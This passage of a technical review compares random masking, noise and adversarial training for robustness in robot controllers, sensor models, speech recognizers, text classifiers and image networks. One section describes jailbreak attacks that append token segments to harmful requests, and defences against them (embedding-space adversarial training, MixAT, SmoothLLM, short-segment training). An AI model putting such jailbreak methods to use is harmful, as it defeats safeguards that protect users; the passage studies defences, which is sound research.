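Measuring only task success would miss some side effects. Training on a black scene camera reduced how often the robot disturbed other objects when that camera froze, from 25.3% to 6.0% of episodes. But in a version without sensors for the robot's own position, training on a black wrist camera increased unintended contact when that camera froze, from 5.9% to 10.0% of steps. The same training also reduced excessive joint speeds.

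### Does training damage have to match test damage?

*Reliable Egocentric Action Anticipation via Temporal Reliability Suppression and Compositional Graph Decoding* (Mohammadi and Rowlands, 2026) compares two ways of randomly altering the input to a model that predicts a person's next action from ten seconds of first-person video. The model receives image features for ten time steps. The mixed method alters three of them in about 60% of clips, setting them to zero half the time and otherwise adding noise or smoothing them. The other method, FrameDrop, replaces three steps with the preceding step. The table shows the percentage of actions that each model predicted correctly.

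| Test damage | Ordinary training | Mixed damage | FrameDrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 28.4 | 32.7 |
| Six steps set to zero | 9.4 | 22.1 | 9.6 |
| Noise at every step | 23.4 | 19.7 | 23.4 |
| Six steps replaced by the preceding one | 24.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 |
| Steps swapped at random | 27.0 | 25.5 | 26.1 |
| Six-step freeze | 32.0 | 25.5 | 30.5 |

Mohammadi and Rowlands interpret their results as a matching effect, in which each recipe prepares the model for damage similar to that used in training. The results on zeroed steps fit this interpretation well, because the mixed recipe more than doubled accuracy there even though the test removed twice as many steps as training did.

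The other results do not fit. The mixed recipe lowered accuracy under noise, although its training included noise. FrameDrop alone did not help even against repeated steps, the damage it imitates. It scored best on noise, repeated steps and freezes only with a decoder that corrects unlikely verb-noun pairs. That combination also had the highest accuracy on clean video, at 36.5%, so its lead may come from better predictions in general.

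Training on damage that resembles the test damage therefore doesn't guarantee a benefit. Zeroed steps may have been easier to learn from because they are obvious and removed most of the ordinary model's accuracy. Freezing the video lowered that model's accuracy by less than two percentage points, so there was little to gain, and the mixed recipe's five-point drop in accuracy on clean data mattered more.

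### Repairs that need no retraining

Software can often repair an input if the missing readings are marked. Gupta (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models*, trained several networks on 150-millisecond windows of readings from 18 channels to predict the electric current in a fusion experiment 100 milliseconds ahead. Setting half of the readings to zero at random raised the error of a recurrent network by 57% and that of a transformer by 85%. Replacing each missing reading with the last valid one removed nearly all of the added error.

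Replacing each missing reading with the last valid one works for scattered gaps because they are short. With half the readings missing, the last valid reading is on average two steps older than the one it replaces, or half a millisecond in a 150-millisecond window of 600 steps. When the whole second half of the window is missing, the replacement can be up to 75 milliseconds older.

Gupta also tested gaps at the end of the window. Losing the last 10% raised the recurrent network's error by 212%, but filling the gap with the last valid reading reduced the increase to 1.7%. With a 20% gap, the error was still 15% higher after filling, and filling helped much less with larger gaps. Windmann and colleagues fill gaps the same way in their benchmark, but long gaps were still among the worst faults.

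The recurrent network behaved much like the last-step model in the theory section. Zeroing the first 60% of the window did not change its error. Gupta trained it only on data without artificial damage. Training with random masks over the end of the window might have taught it to use earlier readings, but the network still could not have recovered information that arrived only during the gap.

Gupta also used the predictions to trigger an alarm before the plasma collapses. With the last quarter of the window missing, the recurrent network gave no warning in any of 50 test runs. Filling the gap with average readings produced a warning in all 50, although the same network had warned in only 52% of runs with working sensors. Every test run ended in a collapse, so an alarm that always goes off would also score 100%. Runs without a collapse are needed to check whether the repaired alarm is useful.

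*Blackout vs. Freeze* tested a similar repair for cameras, replacing the failed camera's internal representation with its average over normal training images. When the scene camera went black, this raised success from 22.7% to 64.7% without retraining, but the share of episodes with disturbed objects also rose, from 6.7% to 13.3%. With a second controller, GR00T, the replacement improved performance when the scene camera froze but reduced it when the camera went black. An average representation may resemble a real view closely enough that a controller acts on it with too much confidence.

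Median aggregation works on the outputs instead and does not require identifying which inputs failed. Jiang's main tests used a controller called Diffusion Policy, but the method also helped a second type, ACT. When two of every seven camera observations were attacked, the median raised ACT's success rate from 1.0% to 59.5%. Blank images were harder to handle. When three of every seven were blank, the median raised Diffusion Policy's success rate only from 12.0% to 18.5%, and with four it had no effect. A controller that receives a blank image often outputs a wrong action within the range of the correct ones, where the median can't reject it. The median is also unlikely to help when a camera fails for the whole task.

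Repairs and training can work together, as mean replacement and channel dropout did in MuViS-C, because the repair turns many kinds of fault into the one kind the model was trained on.

### Random or worst-case masks?

No published experiment appears to train the same sequence model on both random masks and worst-case masks of equal size. In the closest comparison, by Hojjati and Armanfard, adaptive masks outperformed static ones, but the static masks were a poor substitute for random ones.

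Random positions are likely to be enough for natural faults, because a contiguous gap can occur in relatively few places. In a window with ten sensors and 100 time steps, a ten-step gap in one sensor has only 910 possible positions. Ten passes through 10,000 training windows, with one random gap in each, would cover each position about 110 times on average. An attacker who can choose any ten scattered time steps has more than 17 trillion options, too many for any training run to cover at random. Searching for harmful positions is therefore more useful against attackers than against natural faults such as a loose cable.

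Training on random gaps covers every position but minimizes only the average error, so a model can still do badly at one of the 910 places if this helps it elsewhere. PatchTST is occasionally extremely sensitive to a single spike, which shows that a model with good clean accuracy can still have such weak points. A simple compromise is to draw ten random gaps for each window and train on the one with the highest loss. The most harmful 1% of gaps would then appear in almost 10% of training steps. This requires ten evaluations of the model per window but no gradient search or second network.

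Masks also omit most of the values that a faulty sensor can report. If the masked values are always zero, the model never trains on a plausible wrong reading, and the frozen-camera results suggest that training on missing data only partly makes up for this. An engineer can instead draw wrong values at random, as F2F does, or search for the most harmful values within a randomly placed gap. Comparing these two options would show whether searching over values helps, without requiring the difficult search over positions.

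## Experiments in speech and language

Training speech recognizers with random gaps in their input is standard, so speech offers larger tests of masking than sensor data does. A recognizer usually receives a spectrogram, a grid that records how loud each frequency band is at each time step. A gap in time blanks out every band for a short stretch, like a communication failure that cuts off all sensors at once. A gap in frequency blanks out a few bands, like a dead sensor channel.

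### Time masking and added noise

*SpecAugment* (2019) introduced the usual method. For each time mask, the training program draws a random length between zero and a maximum, picks a random starting point and blanks out that many consecutive time steps. It masks frequency bands in the same way. The aim was to help recognizers cope with losing short segments of speech and some frequencies.

Masking also lowers the error on ordinary recordings. *Wav2Aug* (Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli, 2026) trained recognizers with and without masking, using five random seeds. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Masking lowered it from 11.4% to 7.3% on German recordings and from 10.2% to 8.2% on TED talks.

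*SpecAugment on Large Scale Datasets* (Park, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared masking with added noise on Google's speech data. For the noise training, a simulator placed each recording in a random room with real background noise. Time masks lasted up to half a second. The table gives word error rates in percent.

| Training data | Voice search | Voice search with added noise | Synthetic audiobooks | Telephone | YouTube |
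|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 6.7 | 14.3 | 4.5 | 10.3 | 11.3 |
| Noise | 6.6 | 9.6 | 4.6 | 7.8 | 11.8 |
| Masks | 6.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 10.3 |
| Masks on top of noise | 6.9 | 9.7 | 4.5 | 8.2 | 10.8 |
| 80% masked, 20% noisy recordings | 6.3 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 7.2 | 10.4 |

Masking did better than noise training on the four test sets without added noise. On noisy voice search, masking removed only a tenth of the clean-trained model's error, while noise training removed a third. That test favored noise training, because Park and colleagues made its noise with the same simulator they used in training, but masking still gave much less protection against noise.

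The mixture in the last row was best or within 0.1 points of the best everywhere, so an engineer doesn't have to choose between the two. But applying both to the same recording was worse than noise alone on three of the five test sets. The anomaly detector JuRe did benefit from noise and channel masking on the same window, perhaps because the damage was much milder.

Dumoulin Bertucci and Ravanelli also tested nine kinds of damage to the sound wave, one at a time, on three speech-recognition tasks. Adding noise lowered the error most, followed by masking narrow frequency bands and then masking short stretches of time. However, the masked stretches were at most a quarter of a second long, half the maximum that Park and colleagues used.

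The best gap length depends on how long the recording is. On one-second spoken commands, one common SpecAugment setting raised the error from 4.1% to 5.1%, while a milder setting lowered it to 3.6%. The first setting allows a gap of up to a second, which can remove the whole command. The milder one limits each gap to a fifth of the recording. On longer telephone conversations, *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2025) got its best result by using fewer, longer gaps that hid the same share of the recording and also changing where the masking was applied.

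### Real noise, telephone lines and lost packets

Gaussian noise can be a poor substitute for real noise. In *NOPE-HYPE*, Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned two large models, SeamlessM4T and Whisper, to translate spoken English into written Hindi. They trained each version on the same 50 hours of speech with different background sound. The table shows word error rates, in percent, measured against a reference translation.

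| Background in training | SeamlessM4T | Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 57.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 44.7 | 62.7 |
| Pink noise (stronger at low frequencies) | 43.1 | 57.0 |
| Recordings from 12 real environments | 42.9 | 55.6 |
| Simulated environments | 42.2 | 55.5 |

Both models did worse with Gaussian noise than with no noise. The simulated environments did about as well as real recordings. They matched the frequencies of the real recordings and added slow changes in loudness, short bangs and background conversation. When Patel and colleagues kept only the frequency matching, SeamlessM4T's error on noisy speech rose from 44.6% to 46.5%.

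The timing of the noise made little difference. Training with bursts of background conversation gave an error of 46.8% on noisy speech, compared with 46.6% for continuous conversation. The results favor realistic noise over Gaussian noise, but they give no reason to concentrate it in short stretches.

Telephone lines distort the whole recording. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) describes a model that finds the boundaries between words. When trained only on clean audio, the model had an error of 10.4 milliseconds on clean speech and 16.5 to 17.8 milliseconds on speech passed through six codecs, the programs that compress speech for transmission. When half the training recordings had telephone distortion, the codecs added less than a millisecond to the error, and the error on clean speech did not rise. This training also helped with a mobile-phone codec it had not included. The error there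 was 12.7 to 13.2 milliseconds, and adding that codec to the training lowered it only to 12.6. Accuracy improved less on recordings from real telephone lines.

Lost packets are the closest match in speech to a sensor dropout. Mohamed and Schuller (2020), in *I have vxxx bxx connexxxn!*, studied their effect on models that recognize emotion in speech. They simulated losses with a Markov chain, in which the chance of losing a frame depends on whether the previous one arrived. If a loss follows a loss with probability 0.8, losses come in runs of five frames on average. Models did best when packet loss in the training and test data matched and worst when it didn't. Adding lost frames to the training data made models more robust.

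*Enhanced ASR Robustness to Packet Loss with a Front-End Adaptation Network* (2024) instead trains a small network to repair the damaged sound before it reaches Whisper. Its training varies the share of lost frames and the number lost in a row. Neither paper tests whether noise augmentation or adversarial training would protect against lost packets as well.

Better protection against everyday damage would be valuable because good recognizers still make many errors on damaged speech. *FFASR* (2026) tested 24 public systems on speech from distant microphones. Their average word error rate rose from 4.4% with a nearby microphone to 41.3% with a distant one in heavy noise. *Mega-ASR* (2026) points out that several kinds of damage, such as noise, echo and transmission dropout, often occur together in real use.

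### Everyday noise and worst-case noise

In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) tested directly whether noise augmentation protects a speech recognizer from an attacker. They trained each of four recognizers on 100 hours of speech without augmentation, with speed changes alone, and with speed changes, background noise and echo together. The attacker had full access to each model and tried to make it transcribe a chosen sentence by changing the recording as quietly as possible. Each cell in the table gives the result without augmentation, then with all three kinds.

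| Recognizer | Word error on noisy speech (%) | Attack success (%) | Peak level of the attack relative to the speech (dB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec | 5.4 → 5.1 | 100 → 100 | −35.4 → −35.4 |
| Seq2seq 1 | 19.5 → 11.5 | 88.3 → 74.0 | −27.2 → −23.9 |
| Seq2seq 2 | 21.1 → 14.4 | 98.3 → 96.0 | −42.0 → −37.7 |
| Transformer | 19.9 → 18.9 | 100 → 100 | −56.3 → −54.9 |

The two recognizers that improved most on noisy speech also became slightly harder to attack. The attacker needed a peak change about 50% to 60% larger and still succeeded at least 74% of the time. Pizzi and colleagues recommend noise augmentation as a routine step, and the gains on noisy speech justify this, but it is not an adequate defense against attacks.

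Noise may not have caused all the gains. For wav2vec, speed changes alone made the attacker nearly double the peak change to the audio, but combining them with noise and echo had no effect. Differences between training runs could explain this discrepancy.

The √d gap between random and worst-case changes suggests the benefit should be small. A ten-second recording at the usual 16,000 samples per second has 160,000 values, so the gap is a factor of about 400. A recognizer can therefore withstand loud random noise and still fail under a barely audible attack.

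Comparisons between finished recognizers show an even weaker link. In *Speech Robust Bench*, Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024) tested many public models on everyday damage to the audio and on two attacks, one that computes a separate perturbation for each recording and one that uses a single perturbation for all of them. In the next table, the noise column gives the rise in word error rate, adjusted for how much the noise lowers speech quality. The attack columns give the rise in percentage points.

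| Recognizer | Word error on clean speech (%) | Environmental noise | One perturbation for all recordings | One perturbation per recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 8.0 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 53.6 |
| Parakeet RNN-T | 5.9 | 4.2 | 10.9 | 69.1 |
| Canary | 6.0 | 4.4 | 14.8 | 61.7 |
| Whisper base | 9.6 | 8.7 | 2.7 | 88.5 |
| HuBERT XL | 8.4 | 15.5 | 13.9 | 36.8 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 9.7 | 19.0 | 16.6 | 31.1 |

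Among the nine English models that Shah and colleagues compare in detail, the per-recording attack did the least harm to the three models that noise harmed most. The rank correlation between harm from noise and harm from this attack is about −0.5. Between harm from noise and harm from the shared perturbation, it is about +0.5, which makes sense because a change that isn't fitted to the recording acts more like noise. Nine models are too few to establish either correlation, and these models differ in size, design and training data.

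Whisper's results help in judging masking because, according to Shah and colleagues, SpecAugment was the only augmentation used in its training. The large version was the most robust model on audio with everyday damage, probably because its training recordings were varied. But *There is more than one kind of robustness* (2022) found that Whisper was no more robust than earlier recognizers against attacks that aim only to cause errors.

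Adversarial training can improve speech recognition in real noise. In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) used a one-step search to find small worst-case changes and added them to their training data. This made the recognizer more robust to noise and to differences between microphones. Combined with a second training technique, the method cut the word error rate on one noisy test set by 23%. Adversarial training protects against attacks only when they resemble the changes used in training. According to *Beyond Waveform Robustness* (2026), adversarially trained versions of Whisper resisted attacks on the sound wave but not an attack that altered another representation of the sound.

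Nobody appears to have trained the same speech recognizer separately with time masks, added noise, and adversarial perturbations, then tested each version on real noise, lost packets, and attacks. The evidence for sensor data has the same gap.

### Small timing changes in a spiking classifier

Dikmen (2026), in *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, studied a spiking neural network that recognizes 35 spoken words. The network's units communicate through brief pulses, and its input counts the pulses in each of 140 channels during each 5-millisecond step. For 100 recordings, Dikmen tested every possible shift of a single pulse to the step before or after in the same channel. This gave 725,070 altered inputs, or about 7,250 per recording.

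These changes did not lower average accuracy. The classifier was right on 84 of the 100 original recordings, and its expected accuracy after a random move was 84.54%. The increase of 0.54 points is the share of moves that corrected a wrong answer minus the share that made a right answer wrong. But 13 of the 84 correctly classified recordings had at least one move that made the answer wrong, and five recordings accounted for 93% of all harmful moves.

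Random testing would easily miss such cases. If 10 of a recording's 7,250 moves are harmful, a test of 100 random moves has only a 13% chance of finding one. A search that ranked the moves by their gradients had to cover 73% of the possible moves to find all 13 vulnerable recordings. Sparse adversarial training relies on a similar search, so it could also overlook rare weak points.

Training the classifier with random masks over time steps and units evidently did not remove these weak points. It may have reduced their number, but Dikmen did not test a version without masking. The random seed can also matter. Two other spiking classifiers that differed only in their seed had validation accuracies of 72.3% and 72.5%, but one changed its answer 5.2 times as often as the other, mostly because of four recordings. The seed had a similar effect on PatchTST's sensitivity to spikes.

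Moving one pulse at random does almost no harm on average, but an attacker could choose one of the 13 recordings and a harmful move. Dikmen does not present these moves as a model of natural timing errors, which would usually shift many pulses at once.

### Diffuse and localized damage in text

In text, diffuse damage means a small change to the vector of every token (a word or piece of a word). Localized damage means replacing, deleting or adding a few tokens.

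Replacing a token differs from slightly altering its vector in more than location. A slightly altered vector usually corresponds to no token, so no user could type the input that produces it. Replacing a token swaps its whole vector for another token's, so a small limit on the size of vector changes may exclude every real change of wording.

PGD works on vectors much as it does on sensor readings, but tokens can't be changed in small steps. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token segment has more than 10⁹⁰ possible versions. A search can try only a tiny fraction of them, so token-level adversarial training takes a lot of computation.

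Typing errors are the closest equivalent in text to a natural sensor fault. They affect few characters, but one wrong letter can split a familiar word into several unfamiliar tokens. In 2017, Yonatan Belinkov and Yonatan Bisk trained translation models on several kinds of misspelling. Models trained only on artificial errors, such as shuffled letters, did badly on real human errors. Training on a mixture of artificial and real errors gave the best average result, but not the best result on any single kind of error.

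In 2019, Danish Pruthi, Bhuwan Dhingra and Zachary Lipton compared training on random typing errors with training on worst-case ones. A one-character change chosen to do the most harm lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%. They then trained a word-recognition model to recover the intended words from random typing errors, and placed it in front of the classifier. This raised accuracy to 75%, higher than adversarial training did. Learning to repair random damage worked well here, as it did for the anomaly detectors and F2F. Repair has an advantage in text because a dictionary limits what the original word could have been.

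### Training on vectors and on tokens

Most recent adversarial training of language models is meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests. The model trains on altered versions of these requests, with a refusal as the correct answer, and on ordinary requests so that it remains useful.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) searches for the worst small change to the token embeddings, which takes far less compute than searching over tokens. In five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, attacks that change the text succeeded much less often after this training. Training on worst-case diffuse changes to embeddings can therefore protect against worst-case localized changes to text.

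In 2025, Csaba Dékány, Stefan Balauca and colleagues combined vector and token changes in a training method called MixAT. They counted a harmful request as successful if any one of several attacks worked. By this strict measure, fewer than 20% of requests succeeded against MixAT, compared with more than 50% against earlier defenses. Training took about as long as with vector changes alone. This is some of the best evidence in any field for combining diffuse and localized adversarial training.

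SmoothLLM, a 2023 defense, randomly changes characters in several copies of a prompt and follows the majority of the model's responses, similar to Levine and Feizi's vote over masked copies. It made several jailbreak attacks much less successful but slightly reduced the model's ordinary performance.

### Short training segments against longer ones

In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) studied attacks that add a segment of tokens to the end of a harmful request. Longer segments make stronger attacks but take longer to find, so the researchers asked whether training on short segments is enough to defend against long ones.

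Their theory covers a simplified transformer that reads N worked examples and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker adds more examples at the end and can change each by a limited amount. If the model trains against M_train altered examples and faces M_test in use, its expected error under attack is at most of the order

$$d + \frac{d^2}{N} + N^2\left(\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}\right)^4$$

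where d is the number of values in each example. Only the last term depends on the lengths, and it stays the same if M_train grows with the square root of M_test. When the attacker's segment becomes four times as long, the training segment therefore only has to double. The formula does not say how long the training segment must be to begin with.

Fu and colleagues trained five language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on segments of 5 to 50 tokens and attacked them with segments of up to 120 tokens. Training on 20-token segments reduced the success of the attacks by at least 30% in every experiment, including those with 120-token attacks. For one model, training took 13.8 hours with 20 tokens and 20.4 hours with 50.

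When training and testing used the same attack, the correlation between the success rate and the ratio in the formula was above 0.7 for every model. This supports the theory but doesn't confirm the square root. Success rises with the test length and falls with the training length, so a ratio with a different exponent might fit about as well.

The protection transferred unevenly to other attacks. Training on 20-token segments reduced the success rate of one attack that doesn't use added segments from 76% to 0% for the Vicuna model. For another attack, training on 20-token segments reduced the success rate from 84% to 42%, while training on 50-token segments reduced it only to 55%. Longer training segments do not help much when the attack takes a different form. Adversarial training also made the models somewhat less useful on ordinary requests.

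### Differences from sensor data

Jailbreaks come from people who keep trying until something works, so a defense has to hold in the worst case. For sensors that face only natural faults, the average error under those faults is usually the better measure, and a few rare weak points like Dikmen's may be acceptable. Everyday speech recognition resembles the sensor case more than jailbreak defense does.

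The square-root relation probably does not apply to sensor dropouts. A model can learn to ignore an added segment because the original request is still intact, but no training can restore the information lost in a dropout, and longer dropouts lose more. The relation is more plausible for a disturbance that leaves enough good readings elsewhere in the window, and an engineer could test it by training on ten-step bursts and testing on longer ones. Sensor readings also vary continuously, so a real sensor could produce a small worst-case shift, whereas most small changes to a token's vector do not match any real input.

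Model size affects how much computation it takes to search for perturbations, and possibly how much training on them helps. Fu and colleagues trained only a small set of weights added to models pretrained on huge amounts of text. Most sensor models, except forecasters built on language models, are small enough to train from scratch many times, so the computation is less of an obstacle. Augmentation can also help less after large-scale pretraining. In Pizzi and colleagues' experiments, noise augmentation had little effect on the pretrained wav2vec model but cut one smaller recognizer's error on noisy speech by 41%. A small sensor model with little training data may therefore benefit more from well-chosen perturbations than these large models do.

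## Experiments with images

Image researchers have trained the same network on localized and on global perturbations, then tested each version on both. This comparison is still missing for sensors and speech. The image experiments are also relevant because a patch over neighboring pixels resembles a burst over neighboring time steps. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2021. Newer methods score higher on the same tests, but work from 2025 and 2026 has not overturned the main findings.

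### Worst-case rectangles

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, studied attacks that use printed objects: patterned eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, stickers on a stop sign, and a square patch placed anywhere in the image. They simulated all three digitally.

Their defence trains on images that contain a small worst-case rectangle. Searching for the rectangle's position and contents together would be slow, so the program first slides a plain grey rectangle over the image and keeps the position that raises the loss most. It then runs PGD on the pixels inside. A faster version uses the gradient to shortlist 10 or 30 positions and tries only those.

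The table shows the percentage of images that each network classified correctly. For global training and smoothing against patches, it uses the best settings that Wu and colleagues report. For faces, these settings are better than the ones in their summary.

| Test | No defence | Global adversarial training | Smoothing | Rectangle training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, no patch | 99.3 | 90.3 | 97.7 | 99.3 |
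| Faces, patch over 5% of the image | 80.7 | 57.4 | 81.1 | 98.7 |
| Faces, patch over 10% | 41.2 | 53.6 | 58.8 | 97.8 |
| Faces, patch over 20% | 9.8 | 28.9 | 26.6 | 81.2 |
| Traffic signs, no patch | 98.4 | 96.8 | 95.4 | 94.7 |
| Traffic signs, patch over 20% | 33.1 | 51.1 | 48.8 | 72.3 |
| Stop signs with stickers | 25.0 | 42.5 | 62.5 | 90.5 |

Rectangle training was by far the best defence against every localized attack. Against the smallest patch, the face recognizer was less accurate with global training than with no defence. Against the eyeglass frames, which cover 6.5% of the pixels, its accuracy was below 40% with global training and below 20% with smoothing.

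One globally trained face recognizer was robust to the changes it had trained on. It was still right on 74% of images when an attack changed every pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels, while the same attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 0%. This robustness did not transfer to patches.

Perturbation size explains little of the gap. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the rectangle used in training on faces can reach an L2 norm of about 61, compared with about 6 for the global perturbations used in training in the table. But Wu and colleagues also trained a network on global perturbations of up to 32 brightness levels, with an L2 norm of up to 49, and it correctly classified only 40% of faces with a 10% patch.

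Training against rectangle attacks did not help the face recognizer withstand small changes to every pixel. But on traffic signs, it raised accuracy from 62% to between 77% and 80% when every pixel could change by 4 levels.

The rectangle-trained networks also resisted triangles and heart shapes, so the shape used in training did not have to match the shape of the attack. The results favor localized over global worst-case training. But Wu and colleagues did not train on random rectangles, so the results do not show how much the search for the worst case contributed. Searching with more PGD steps inside the rectangle did not consistently improve accuracy on the stickered stop signs, which was 85% with 7 steps, 79% with 20 and 90.5% with 30.

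### Noise in patches or over the whole image

Lopes, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Robustness Without Sacrificing Accuracy with Patch Gaussian Augmentation*, added Gaussian noise to a randomly placed square in each training image, and compared this with blanking out a square and with adding noise to the whole image. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10-C, which applies 15 kinds of everyday damage to the CIFAR-10 test images, including noise, blur, fog and compression. The last two columns give each network's error on the damaged images relative to that of an ordinarily trained network, so lower is better.

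| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Error, all damage | Error, damage other than noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blank square, 16 pixels wide | 97.0 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Noise over the whole image | 94.1 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Noise in a square | 96.6 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Global adversarial training | 87.3 | 1.05 | 1.16 |

Noise in a square gave the lowest error on damaged images and did not reduce accuracy on clean ones. But the squares were large. On CIFAR-10, the best ones were about 25 pixels wide in a 32-pixel-wide image and covered roughly 40% of it on average, because some extended past the edge. The benefit may therefore come from leaving part of each image clean rather than from concentrating the damage.

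Two later papers support this explanation. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, added noise across the whole image but left half of the training images clean. They also tuned the noise level and started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. On corruptions other than noise, accuracy rose from 42.3% to 47.1%, while the patch method of Lopes and colleagues reached 43.7%.

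In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) tested how the share of clean images in training affects accuracy on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 80.5% when they added noise to every training image and 85.0% when they added it to half of them. They found that a network trained only on noisy images adapts to one noise level and does worse at lower levels. When an input has many values, random noise vectors all have nearly the same length, so the network never trains on anything close to a clean image.

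The same can happen with sensor data. In a window of 100 values, the length of a Gaussian noise vector typically varies by only about 7%. Leaving half of the training windows clean is an easy remedy, and any comparison between noise and sparse training should include it. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, this remedy raised accuracy on damaged images from 46.7% to 55.2% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 86.4% to 83.8%.

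### The size of searched perturbations

Rusak and colleagues found that existing adversarially trained networks were less accurate than ordinary ones on images with everyday damage. Accuracy on ImageNet-C, the ImageNet version of the damage test, was 29.1% after global adversarial training and 39.2% after ordinary training.

Kireev and colleagues traced much of this problem to the size of the training perturbations. On CIFAR-10-C, ordinary training gave 74.6% accuracy. Adversarial training gave 73.8% with the usual limit of 8 brightness levels per pixel and 82.7% with a limit of 1 level. A small L2 limit gave 83.4%, even though the everyday damage was about ten times as large in L2 norm as the training perturbations. With such small limits, a one-step search was enough, and training took 1.3 hours instead of 0.8.

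This suggests also testing a smaller perturbation limit on MuViS-C, where PGD raised clean error by a third. CIFAR-10 pixel values have a standard deviation of about 0.25, so one brightness level is about 0.016 standard deviations. The smallest limit Brandt and colleagues considered was 0.05. A smaller limit might keep some of the robustness while losing less clean accuracy.

Adversarial search added little to training with well-tuned noise. On CIFAR-10-C, training with noise in half of the images gave 85.0% accuracy, against 83.4% with small adversarial perturbations, but the test also includes noise, which favors noise training. Rusak and colleagues combined noise and search by training a second network to generate the most harmful noise distribution, with independent values at each pixel. Changing an image's predicted class then took almost twice as much Gaussian noise as after ordinary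 noise training. But on images damaged in ways other than noise, accuracy rose only from 47.1% to 47.7%.

### Fast and slow changes

Ford and colleagues found that noise training and adversarial training can make fog and contrast changes more harmful. Yin, Lopes and colleagues explain this in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019) in terms of frequency, which measures how quickly brightness varies across an image. The table gives accuracy in percent on four kinds of damage from CIFAR-10-C. For the last column, they trained on every kind of damage except the one tested.

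| Test damage | Ordinary training | Noise | Global adversarial training | All other kinds of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise (grain, as in dim light) | 68 | 92 | 83 | 93 |
| Glass blur | 57 | 80 | 80 | 85 |
| Fog | 90 | 72 | 73 | 91 |
| Reduced contrast | 82 | 57 | 77 | 90 |

Photographs consist mostly of slow changes in brightness, while noise contains fast and slow changes equally. A network can therefore resist noise by ignoring fine detail and relying on slow changes, but fog and reduced contrast disturb these. To check this, Yin and colleagues added noise of a fixed L2 norm that contained only the slowest changes. The ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the other two.

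However, training on noise with the same frequencies as a corruption doesn't always make a network robust to it. When Yin and colleagues trained on random noise with the same frequencies as fog, accuracy on the heaviest fog fell from 74% to 46%. They suggest that a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies, because these carry most of the information in a photograph.

Bias and drift are slow changes, so on this account noise training and global adversarial training should make a sensor model more vulnerable to them. In MuViS-C, however, bias was one of the corruptions for which PGD reduced relative degradation the most. This may be because the sensor models estimate a number, so shrinking their weights can reduce the effect of an offset, as in the linear theory, whereas shrinking all of a classifier's scores leaves the same class on top. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found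 in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. An engineer should therefore measure them for each sensor model.

Frequency is also little help in deciding whether perturbations should be localized. A one-step spike contains all frequencies equally, as Gaussian noise does on average, but a network can respond to the two very differently.

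### Similar and varied training damage

The last column of the table is good evidence for training on many kinds of simulated damage. Average accuracy rose from 76% to 92% over the 13 kinds that Yin and colleagues could test this way. Accuracy fell only under changed brightness, by less than a point. But many of the omitted kinds closely resembled kinds that stayed in the training set. Shot noise, for example, looks much like speckle noise.

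Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, measured how much the similarity between training changes and test damage matters. They trained networks with 512 combinations of nine basic image changes, such as shifts and color adjustments. For each combination, they measured the distance between the test damage and the most similar training change in an ordinary network's internal representation. A smaller distance predicted lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 kinds of damage. Only a small share of the training images had to resemble the test damage for error to be lower.

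Mintun and colleagues then built a new test from ten kinds of image damage unlike those in ImageNet-C but about equally hard for an ordinary network. Training with noise in patches lowered the error from 58.1% to 49.3% on ImageNet-C, but only from 57.7% to 56.6% on the new test. AugMix, which combines several kinds of image changes, kept more of its advantage, with errors of 49.2% on ImageNet-C and 52.4% on the new test.

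More recent work also finds that transfer is limited. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026), fine-tuning on blurred or noisy images helped only with new images damaged in the same way, though it did no harm. Augmentation is still the main approach, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), and it has continued to improve. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi et al., 2025) reached 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C by adding computer-generated images and repainting images in different artistic styles, compared with 89.6% for the best combination that Kireev and colleagues tested.

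These results favor training sensor models on a broad mixture of simulated faults and testing them on faults that are truly different. Measuring the distance between faults in a network's internal representation would reveal overlaps like the one between packet loss and missing data in SensorFault-Bench.

### Training against several norms

Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, trained one network against L-infinity, L2 and L1 perturbations. They tried three ways of combining the attacks. The first runs a separate search for each norm and trains on the most harmful result. The second trains on all three results. The third runs a single search that, at each iteration, tries a step for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. The table shows percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The L1 attacks include some that change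 only a few pixels.

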